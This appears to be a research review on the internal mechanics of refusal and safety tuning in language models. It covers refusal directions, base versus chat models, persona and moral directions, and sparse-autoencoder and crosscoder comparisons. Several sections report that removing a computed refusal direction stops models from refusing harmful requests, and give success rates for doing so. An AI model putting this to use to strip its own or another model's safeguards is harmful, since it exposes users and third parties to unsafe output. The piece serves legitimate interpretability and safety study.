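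The near-identical results also depend on strong steering, since the directions' effects are hard to tell apart once a model refuses almost everything. With weaker steering, Gemma refused 38% to 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. Safety directions generally took effect at lower steering strengths than the others.

The directions differed more in how they made the models refuse. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand. Steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it explained that it was an AI and could not steal anything. The direction for incomplete requests can hardly represent a moral objection to theft, since it makes the model refuse by saying it doesn't understand. The effect on wording was clearest in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for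 requests that treat the model as human mostly produced refusals about safety.

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed one direction, computed from safety prompts. For each category, they tested requests that Gemma had refused before the intervention. The table shows some of the results for Gemma.

| Category | Similarity to the general safety direction | Harmless prompts refused when steering along the category's own direction | Refusals left after removing the safety direction |
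|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 100% | 0% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 100% | 6% |
| Treats the model as human | 0.23 | 97% | 45% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 97% | 45% |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 93% | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 94% | 34% |

In the four non-safety categories, refusal rates remained at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in most cases across the three models. The lowest were 0.11 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen, both for incomplete requests. The researchers infer that these refusals depend partly on something outside the safety direction. This is plausible, but some of the remaining responses may not be refusals in the usual sense, because the classifier also counted requests for clarification. A model cannot properly answer an incomplete question even if it has no internal tendency to refuse.

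### A shared core with additions

To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model had answered. Some top features recurred across categories, and the researchers call these a shared core. Others appeared in only one or a few categories and were linked to a particular style or subject, such as disclaimers about legal advice. Steering with the average of ten top features per category again made the models refuse both kinds of prompts more often, while random features had a much weaker effect.

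Their account can be written with three perpendicular unit vectors, where c is the shared core, a is an addition for crime, and b is an addition for requests that treat the model as human. The crime direction is (c + a)/√2 and the other is (c + b)/√2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Adding either direction raises c by the same amount and makes the model refuse, while a or b affects the wording of the refusal.

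The same structure can produce uniform results when researchers add directions and uneven results when they remove them. Suppose a request that treats the model as human has the activation c + b. Removing the crime direction leaves ½c + b − ½a, so half of the core c survives, which may be enough for a refusal. For a crime request with the activation c + a, the same removal reduces the activation to zero.

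The evidence for the core is less precise than this arithmetic. Joad and colleagues report that in Gemma, 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. But few features are active on any one prompt, so the top-1,000 lists may include many that barely distinguish the two groups, which would inflate the overlap. The shared features also lack a single clear meaning. GPT-4 labelled one as concerning harmful public messages in one set of prompts and unsupported media formats in another.

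The core does not explain every result, however. In Gemma, adding the general safety direction made the model refuse every test prompt, but removing it stopped only 1.8% of refusals on a mixed set. Removing any of the other ten category directions stopped at most 14%. When the general safety direction was recomputed from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset, removing it stopped 76%. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70–87% of refusals across the three models. But their detailed results list the same figures for the best of several ways of choosing prompts, and simple mixtures averaged only 35–46%. The effect of removing a refusal direction can therefore depend heavily on the prompts used to compute it.

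### Control without the whole mechanism

These findings are consistent if one direction can control a behaviour without being the whole mechanism behind it. Adding or removing a direction doesn't show what else feeds into the decision or how the model reached it. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal across a wide range of models, mostly on plainly dangerous requests. Wollschläger and colleagues found other directions that also control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can assess a request as harmful without refusing it, and Joad and colleagues found refusals that partly persist after the safety direction is removed.

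In some newer models, removing a single direction does not cleanly eliminate refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Removing a direction computed at the end of the prompt stopped only 4% of refusals, and removing one computed at the end of the reasoning stopped none. Removing a direction averaged over the reasoning eliminated refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. Refusal in this model seems to be spread across more of the computation, although a better method might still find a single direction that controls it.

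### Why control does not reveal origin

If removing a direction stops a finished chat model from refusing, that result is consistent with three training histories. Pretraining might have formed both the direction and its link to refusal, and tuning might only have strengthened them. Pretraining might instead have formed a direction for harm, and tuning might have added the step from harm to refusal. Or tuning might have built the refusal direction from scratch. All three histories also predict the same result from adding the direction, so neither experiment can distinguish them.

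Editing the weights doesn't distinguish these histories either. The edit erases everything a matrix writes along r̂, including whatever it wrote there before tuning, so it does more than undo tuning. The edit is low-rank because the researchers chose to remove a single direction, so its rank doesn't tell us the rank of the change that tuning made.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) computed refusal directions for an OLMo model at several stages of training. Removing the direction reduced refusals after supervised tuning, and reduced them more after DPO and reinforcement learning, although the direction stayed much the same through these later stages. Removal had almost no effect in the base model, but that model rarely refused the test prompts anyway, and a representation may exist before it has any influence on refusal. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models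 do refuse some requests, through a much weaker mechanism. To establish where the direction came from, researchers need to test whether it can cause refusal in a base model, or whether they can rebuild it from features the base model already has.

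## Tests on models before safety tuning

If safety tuning reweights what a network learned in pretraining, the representations it uses should already be in the base model. Researchers can look for them in the base model's behaviour or activations, or they can move a direction from one version of the model to the other. The last test is the most demanding, because a base model's later layers would not be expected to respond to a direction that tuning had created.

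### Refusals without safety tuning

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that base models refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, with each prompt laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

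The exact rates matter less than the contrast, because a small edit to the prompt can considerably change a base model's output. The dialogue format matters too. One reader of the post suggested that a base model would write a "henchman" with fewer scruples than an "assistant". A base model that refuses is predicting what a certain kind of speaker would say, and it might well comply when continuing a different story.

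Kissane and colleagues then computed a refusal direction in the base and chat versions of each model, taking the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests over 32 pairs. In Qwen and Gemma, adding either version's direction to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and also made it refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. So these base models already had a representation that controlled refusal, and chat tuning seems to have strengthened it.

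The results for LLaMA 1 were more mixed. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still made the base model refuse more, but the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't do what the user wants. Removing a direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, removing the direction computed from Vicuna's own activations worked, but removing the base model's direction did not. The researchers conclude that tuning added new or different refusal mechanisms to this model.

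### The contamination objection

LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three models whose training data certainly predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The web now contains many chatbot transcripts, including refusals, so a newer base model may have learned to refuse by training on the output of safety-tuned models. In that case, it is not really a model "before safety tuning".

Readers of the post pointed out two further routes. Developers may add synthetic text or examples of instructions to the pretraining data, and the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes both practices. Developers also filter pretraining data, as Google did for Gemma 2 to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering can encourage refusal even if it adds no refusals. Suppose that for every ten harmful requests in the raw text, nine get a helpful answer and one gets a refusal. If a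 filter deletes eight of the nine helpful answers, refusals rise from a tenth of the responses to half.

A small amount of pretraining text may be enough to change a base model's behavior. In a controlled experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) made about 1% of a model's pretraining text synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the base model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% without those documents.

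The main reply is that older models also refuse. LLaMA 1's web data all dates from before November 2022, and its other sources, such as books and code, are unlikely to contain chatbot-style refusals. Kissane and colleagues also cite results for the Llama 2 7B base model, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022. In the discussion under the post, they added a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the public Pile dataset. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when an introduction described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. Many of these refusals were incompetent, though, and without a matching rate for harmless requests it is hard to know whether Pythia was responding to the harm or declining everything.

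These replies show that a base model can learn to refuse without chatbot transcripts, but they don't support the more important finding, that base and chat models share a refusal mechanism. The evidence for that comes from Qwen and Gemma, the two models that may be contaminated, and most of it disappears in LLaMA 1, the one clean model with a full set of tests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that LLaMA 1 may be less capable. Size alone can't be the reason, since the directions carried over well in a Qwen model with a fourteenth as many parameters, but training data could be, since newer models learn from more and better data.

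Contamination doesn't change the finding that Gemma had the mechanism before tuning began, so tuning did not build it. But contamination could undermine the whole result as evidence that ordinary human writing gives a model the means to refuse. The OLMo results in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* also showed that refusal is not universal in base models.

A much cleaner test is now possible, using a base model trained without any chatbot text. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The model's developers also made a conversational version without using modern chat transcripts or instruction data. Researchers could compute a refusal direction in either version and try it in the other.

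### The Assistant Axis

Refusal is only one habit of the assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the character as a whole. They instructed three tuned models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and asked each role the same 240 questions. For every role that a model played convincingly, they averaged its activations over the answers. They also averaged the activations when the model answered as itself. The axis is the difference:

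Assistant Axis = mean(default answers) − mean(all roles)

In all three models, this direction lay close to the main axis along which the roles differed. Analysts and reviewers were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Steering the models towards the Assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. In a gentler intervention, the researchers raised activations to a typical value on the axis only when they fell below it. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on general tests.

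Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis came from pretraining by extracting it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the activations of the base models. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. With steering towards the Assistant, the speakers in the completions were more often therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

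This shows that the base models' later layers already associate the direction with helpful people, even though the researchers computed it from an AI assistant's activations. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from human characters in the base model, and that tuning added the association with being an AI.

The result does not show that the Assistant Axis was already a main axis in the base models. Suppose a base model's activations normally vary by 0.1 along this axis and by 5 along another direction. The axis then accounts for almost none of the differences between characters, but adding 3 along it may still change the output in an orderly way, because later layers can respond to it.

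A result from Lu and colleagues comes closer to the stronger claim. They repeated their analysis of the roles on the Gemma base model and found main axes nearly identical to those of the tuned model. But they did this by running the tuned model's answers through the base model, so the differences between the texts already reflected how the tuned model plays characters. The base model evidently distinguished the characters in much the same way, but this doesn't establish whether characters in its own writing would differ along the same axes.

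The Assistant Axis is also not a scale from bad to good. When the researchers gave a tuned Qwen model a role and then a harmful question, roles further from the Assistant tended to produce more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Making an assistant by steering alone

Lu and colleagues nudged a base model towards helpful characters, but it still only completed sentences. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an attempt to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a working assistant without changing its weights. Training adjusted only a vector added to the residual stream at each of the model's 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers in all, to make the model better at predicting the text of example conversations. A version with three vectors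 per layer worked better, and its roughly 276,000 numbers are still less than 0.01% of the model's size.

With the vectors in place, the model followed instructions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and usually stopped when its turn was over. Another language model graded it on 25 short conversations, and the best versions scored close to the ordinary tuned model. The steered model's main weakness was that, in long or repetitive conversations, it started writing the user's next message. One of the best versions typically managed six to eight exchanges before this happened.

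The title overstates the result, because the author found the vectors by training on chat data, which is itself a form of post-training. The experiment is still informative because this training could change so little. Each vector is the same for every input, so it can't carry the answer to any particular question. It can only shift the activations by a fixed amount, like the offset in the bypass example, and so change which of the model's existing neurons become active. The knowledge of France's capital, and of how to explain it politely, has to come from the frozen network.

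This is strong evidence that reweighting is enough to produce an assistant, at least in this model. It is less clear whether ordinary tuning works the same way. The trained vectors were much smaller than the model's normal activations, and the author suspects that full tuning uses a very different mechanism. The contamination objection also applies, since a recent Qwen base model was probably trained on many conversations with AI assistants. The evaluation measured helpfulness and coherence, but not whether the steered model would refuse a harmful request.

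### A moral direction in pretrained models

Before chatbots were common, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for morality in a pretrained model in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They used BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", turned each question into a vector, and found the direction along which the vectors differed most, which accounted for 25.64% of the variation. They called it the moral direction and used a phrase's position along it as a moral score, scaled so that "killing people" scored −1.

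The scores correlated well with people's judgements, at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 people recruited online. They also varied somewhat with context, since "killing time" scored 0.4. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, close to "stealing", and "helping old people" scored only 0.1. When the researchers started from random verbs instead of morally charged ones, the main direction correlated at best moderately with human judgements. They stressed that BERT reflects the norms of the people who wrote its training text and should not give moral advice.

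A later study complicates the claim that the direction came from pretraining. Schramowski and colleagues had computed one vector per question with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on pairs of sentences. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure without that training, by averaging the vectors of a question's tokens. For an English BERT model, the correlation with human judgements was −0.13, compared with 0.79 for Sentence-BERT. A Chinese BERT model still reached 0.70 with the same averaging.

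The extra training taught the model to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Because this wasn't training in ethics, the moral associations probably came from pretraining, and the extra training seems to have made them prominent enough for this method to find. The method looks only at the direction of greatest variation, so it can miss a moral distinction that exists in the network but isn't the largest difference between sentences. A probe trained on human judgements might have found the distinction in the untuned model too. Hämmerl and colleagues also found that their models relied heavily on individual words and often handled negation wrongly, so a good part of the moral direction may have reflected how nasty individual words were.

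Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, separated word recognition from something closer to moral judgement by probing a small OLMo model during pretraining. One set of sentence pairs differed in a single loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes could tell these apart with about 95% accuracy after 4,000 training steps, or around 8 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the eventual total. In a harder set, the moral difference depended on how milder words combined, as in lying to one's parents to protect a brother and lying to them to humiliate him.

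Probes began to succeed on the loaded words at step 1,000 and on the harder pairs at around step 5,000. A classifier based only on which words were present got 63% of the harder pairs right, so success on them doesn't by itself show that the model combines meanings. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words, and the probes still worked. This shows that a base model can represent some moral distinctions that go beyond vocabulary, though not whether it uses them.

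### Moral representations before and after tuning

The most direct comparison of base and tuned models comes from Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they computed a direction from about 200 short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

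All five directions separated the posts to some degree in all seven base models. In every case, a post that expressed the foundation scored higher than one that didn't more than 55% of the time. That is a low minimum, since chance would give 50% and the researchers chose the best layer for each comparison. The separation was clearest in a Qwen2.5 model. Yu and colleagues attribute these results to next-token prediction on natural language alone, but they cannot be sure of that for Qwen models, whose developers have put instruction data into pretraining.

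The effect of tuning varied by model. It made care stand out more in the smaller Llama model and sanctity in Mistral, weakened all five foundations in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and changed the largest Llama model little. Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each direction as the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering of the same relative strength had about three and a half times as much effect in the tuned version of the smaller Llama model as in its base version, and about 20 times as much in Mistral. In the Qwen models, tuning reduced the effect by a factor of two to four.

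This is roughly what one would expect from reweighting, since the distinctions exist in both versions and tuning changes how much they matter. But the direction for care may differ between the two versions, and moving directions from one version to the other is a better test of whether it does. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They moved directions from the base model to the tuned model, whereas Lu and colleagues moved them from tuned to base. They had checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B describe what a character called Alex would do, once when Alex was evil and once when he was harmless, and took the difference between the average activations. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

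The method began to work after 0.22% of pretraining, about as soon as the model could write coherent text. Directions from these early checkpoints still steered the fully tuned model towards the same traits. They had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining, so they shared about 9% of their squared length. That is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the early and late directions still differ substantially.

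DPO accounted for most of the reduction in how strongly the evil and sycophantic directions could steer the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and tuning "only tunes its volume". This fits the persona selection model, the hypothesis that tuning mainly selects one of the characters a base model can already play. Their test shows that old directions survive tuning, but tuning may also have added new ones. In Apertus 8B, another open model, the old directions did not all survive. Those for rudeness and sycophancy from before the 13-trillion-token mark mostly kept working in the tuned version, while those for evil, the trait closest to morality, had almost no effect.

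Studies of what models express find a larger role for tuning. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) presents models with conflicts between social roles and classifies the values in their reasoning. In family cases, benevolence was the leading concern in 37% of an OLMo 2 base model's answers, 64% after supervised tuning and 83% in the final version. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances during tuning and found that supervised tuning largely set them. Preference tuning on widely used datasets changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs with sharply different values, preference tuning could override the stances set by supervised tuning.

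The base model in *RoleConflictBench* already had a recognisable profile, showing more concern for humanity at large and for following rules than the other models. Tuning replaced that profile but did not necessarily create any new moral concept, since a model has to represent benevolence before it can favour it 37% of the time. But the rate at which a model favours benevolence is much closer to a moral disposition than the ability to represent it, and the two stages of tuning more than doubled that rate in this model.

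## Comparing learned features before and after tuning

Each test on a base model started from a concept the researchers had already chosen, such as refusal or the Assistant character, so it would miss a change that nobody suspected. Sparse autoencoders allow a broader search because researchers don't have to name the features first. To compare two models, researchers either train a dictionary of features on the base model and apply it to the tuned model, or train a single dictionary on both.

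### Trying a base model's dictionary on its tuned version

Leaving out a constant, an autoencoder rebuilds an activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction in the dictionary, and each z is how active that feature is on the input. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest z values and sets the rest to zero. If tuning had added many new features, a dictionary from the base model would lack the directions needed to reconstruct the tuned model's activations, and the reconstruction error would rise sharply.

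Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran this test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For three layers of each base model, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text, with 100 features active on each token. They measured the share of variation in activations that the dictionary did not explain. This share rose by about 5% when they switched from pretraining text to chat logs, and by another 2–3% when they also switched from the base model to the chat model.

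The total loss was therefore 7–8%, most of it from the change of text. Tuning accounted for only 2–3%, which fits the reweighting account better than the total does. A dictionary trained on the chat model did about 9% better than the borrowed one, despite having a quarter of the training data. The Qwen models showed almost no loss at any step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't really show the effect of learning to chat in these models.

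### Feature drift

Kissane and colleagues had already found that base dictionaries transfer, and attributed this to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues tested that explanation by running the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text through both models. On 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Even on those tokens, the dictionary still worked. Its reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than to the base model's, with a squared distance only 0.3 to 0.7 times as large.

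The researchers then compared which features were active in the two models on these tokens. They divided the number active in both models by the number active in at least one, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared about 18 to 67 features on the same token. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their account, tuning changes when and how strongly existing features become active and doesn't create new ones, which amounts to reweighting.

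The overlap figures probably exaggerate the drift. The researchers looked only at tokens where the activations had moved furthest, and a small shift can change which features make the cut-off. If the 100th-largest feature has an activation of 0.50 and the next has 0.49, a change of 0.02 can swap them. To interpret a ratio of 0.3, we would need to know how far the overlap falls after a random disturbance of the same size.

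### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues tested whether drift matters for safety in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues had, from activations just before the answer begins. They then ranked the dictionary's features by how much more active each one was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each ranking, they approximated the refusal direction as closely as they could with a weighted sum of the top 64 features, using only non-negative weights.

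They then intervened on the chat model with each approximation, removing it on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones.

| Features ranked using | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

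Without intervention, all the answers to harmful requests were safe. Removing the chat model's mixture of features worked about as well as removing the true refusal direction. Only five features were in both top-64 lists. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model refuses by using features that the base model already had but didn't apply to harmful requests.

A similarity of 0.51 means the mixture accounts for about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The remaining three quarters could contain something new. But removing the mixture nearly eliminated refusals, even though it takes away only about a quarter of an activation's component along the refusal direction. The 64 features may therefore include the part that matters most. It is also possible that many directions in this region control refusal, as the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest.

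The way the features are ranked is another reason for caution. A feature tends to be more active on harmful requests if its direction lines up with the difference between harmful and harmless activations, which in the chat model is the refusal direction. The ranking therefore favours any entry that happens to point that way. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the 64 closest of 65,536 random directions to a given direction each have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.07, but their best linear combination reaches about 0.5. If the ranking picked out the closest entries perfectly, a dictionary of random directions would do about as well as the real one.

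So the figure of 0.51 is not evidence that these features are meaningful. The interventions are better evidence, but the base model's features are a poor control for them because their mixture was less similar to the refusal direction. A mixture of 32 features from the chat model's ranking, with a similarity of 0.44, already controlled refusal well. The effect might depend on similarity alone. Removing a mixture of random directions with a similarity of 0.5 would test this.

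### Whether the base model lacked refusal

In the tests on untuned models, Gemma 2 9B refused harmful requests, and a direction from its own activations controlled those refusals. This is hard to reconcile with Galichin and colleagues' description of refusal as "absent in base models". If Gemma's base models do have a working refusal mechanism, it is unclear why the features that mark harmful requests in the base model have so little effect in the chat model.

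Differences in the prompts may explain much of it. Kissane and colleagues formatted each request as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, whereas Galichin and colleagues gave the base model a bare instruction followed by a line break. In a forum, an exam or a novel, the text after such an instruction is seldom a refusal, so the base model's refusal features may have been inactive. Its top 64 features would then mostly reflect the subject matter of harmful requests, such as weapons or fraud. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so removing signs of a harmful subject need not stop a refusal.

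The studies also differ in model size. The dictionary Galichin and colleagues used may have represented refusal poorly, because it was trained only on pretraining text, where refusals are rare. They cite a case study in which a base model's dictionary approximated the refusal direction when trained mainly on chat data.

A simple test would be to rank the base model's features again using dialogue prompts. If far more than five features then appeared in both models' top 64, the chat model would be using much the same refusal features as the base model, in a wider range of settings. The drift hypothesis allows for refusal to exist before tuning. If the base model refuses only when it continues certain dialogues, and tuning makes refusal the default, that is a more straightforward case of reweighting than if tuning had assembled refusal from unrelated parts.

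### One dictionary for both models

A dictionary trained only on the base model cannot contain a feature that the base model lacks. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this problem by learning from both models at once. For each input, a crosscoder computes a single activation fⱼ for each feature, but gives the feature two directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model:

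base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If a feature is useful only for rebuilding the chat model's activations, its b should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖))

A feature with equal lengths in the two models scores 0.5. One with a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.95, and any feature scoring above 0.9 counts as chat-only. Early work with crosscoders found many chat-only features, which looked like direct evidence that tuning creates new features.

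Much of that evidence was an artefact of training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which for each active feature is proportional to ‖b‖ + ‖c‖, the combined length of its base and chat vectors. Suppose that a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and that training minimises the squared error plus 0.3 times the combined length. The best length is then 0.85 for the chat vector and exactly zero for the base vector, because even a very short base vector would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. The crosscoder therefore represents the concept as chat-only, although it is present in both models.

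The same penalty also allows a shared concept to split into two features. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept, each with a length of 1, also add a total of 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both features pointing in the same direction.

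To find the false positives, they measured how well a rescaled version of each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They used crosscoders for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the standard crosscoder failed the test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features and doesn't penalise their length. Splitting a concept in this crosscoder uses two of the allowed active features instead of one, and most of its chat-only features passed.

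### What the surviving features do

Some of these features have clear meanings. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, activating strongly on "I really don't like french people!" but not on a question about building a bomb. Others respond to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, which rarely appear in the ordinary text used to train base models.

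Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat directions of chosen features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of a response, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the half with the lowest closed 6%. (These were halves of the 3,176 highest-scoring features, so even the second half leaned towards the chat model.)

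The dictionary still missed a lot. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses. Over that longer span, copying the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than copying the part it reconstructed. The unreconstructed part therefore contains at least as much of what shapes the later course of an answer as the dictionary's features do.

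These results could reflect the same change as feature drift, although the two findings seem to contradict each other. Suppose the base model has a direction that is active on legal warnings, and tuning makes it active on requests for bombs as well. A dictionary from the base model would show an old feature with a new trigger. A crosscoder, however, gives each feature a single activation shared by both models, so one feature cannot be active in the chat model and inactive in the base model on the same input. The crosscoder would need a separate feature for bomb requests, with the old direction for the chat model and zero for the base model. That feature would look chat-only even though its direction was already in the base model.

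Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with a different activation pattern. Chat-only features are therefore evidence of a new response to certain inputs, but not of a new representation. Comparing each feature's chat direction with a dictionary of the base model's features would help separate the two cases. A close match would suggest an old feature whose activation pattern had changed, but a poor match might only mean that the base dictionary was incomplete.

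### Changes that stable activations hide

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that features changed a lot while activations stayed nearly the same. The largest change came from training a small Gemma 3 model on logical inference. Safety tuning on 2,000 examples had a milder effect. In a late layer, the similarity before and after tuning was 0.980 for the raw activations and 0.707 for the features. Both can be true because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.98 still differ by a fifth of their length.

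The paper also claims that safety tuning is unusual because it disrupts early layers more than late ones. It counts 30 disrupted features in an early layer and 10 in a late one, whereas tuning on mathematics and tool use gave the opposite pattern. But the paper lists the top ten features for each direction in which the activations changed abnormally, so the counts reflect only the number of directions, which was three in the early layer and one in the late layer. The similarity figures suggest the opposite of the paper's claim, because the features changed less in the early layer (0.898) than in the late one (0.707).

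An AI judge classified only two of the 30 early disrupted features, and none of the ten late ones, as related to safety. Most concerned reasoning, formatting, code or unrelated trivia. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that the neurons most important for safety promoted unrelated words. Either safety tuning works largely through general-purpose features, or researchers' descriptions of features capture only part of what the features do.

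*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* shows that the answer can also depend on the tuning method. It compares six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: two kinds of reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO), DPO, and three alternatives to DPO (SimPO, ORPO and KTO). All six used versions of the same general preference data. After tuning with KTO or GRPO, linear probes could separate preferred from rejected answers more easily than before. PPO and SimPO left the separation about as easy, while DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three model families.

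In crosscoder comparisons, most features remained shared after every tuning method, which supports the view that tuning reuses pretrained features. However, DPO rotated many of the shared features, and ORPO weakened them. The ORPO result may partly reflect damage to the model, since one model's average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12.

Rotation makes it hard to distinguish old features from new ones. A feature rotated by 10 degrees is plainly the old one, and one rotated by 90 degrees has nothing left of the old direction. Between those angles, whether a crosscoder feature counts as shared or redirected depends on a threshold that the researchers set. It matters more whether later layers respond to the rotated direction as they did to the original, but the study didn't test this by intervening on the models.

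In both this study and the one on Gemma 3, the models labelled "base" were already instruction-tuned, so the results describe what further tuning does to an assistant. The features that turn a text predictor into an assistant, whether learned in pretraining or created by tuning, would already have been present at the first measurement. Both studies are good evidence that small changes in behaviour can come with varied internal changes, but they cannot show whether safety tuning originally created its features or reused ones from pretraining.

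### The streetlight objection

Reused features may appear to dominate because researchers have better tools for finding them than for finding new ones. This objection is strongest against dictionary transfer, which describes any change from tuning in terms of the base model's features. A new direction will therefore show up as a mixture of old ones plus some error.

That error is an average over all tokens, so it can be small even if the old dictionary misses features that tuning created. Suppose a new feature accounts for half of the variation on one token in a thousand. Missing it completely would raise the average unexplained share by only 0.05 percentage points. Features that matter for safety are likely to be rare in this way, since few tokens in ordinary chat logs belong to a harmful request. The old dictionary could therefore miss many of them with a loss of only 2–3%.

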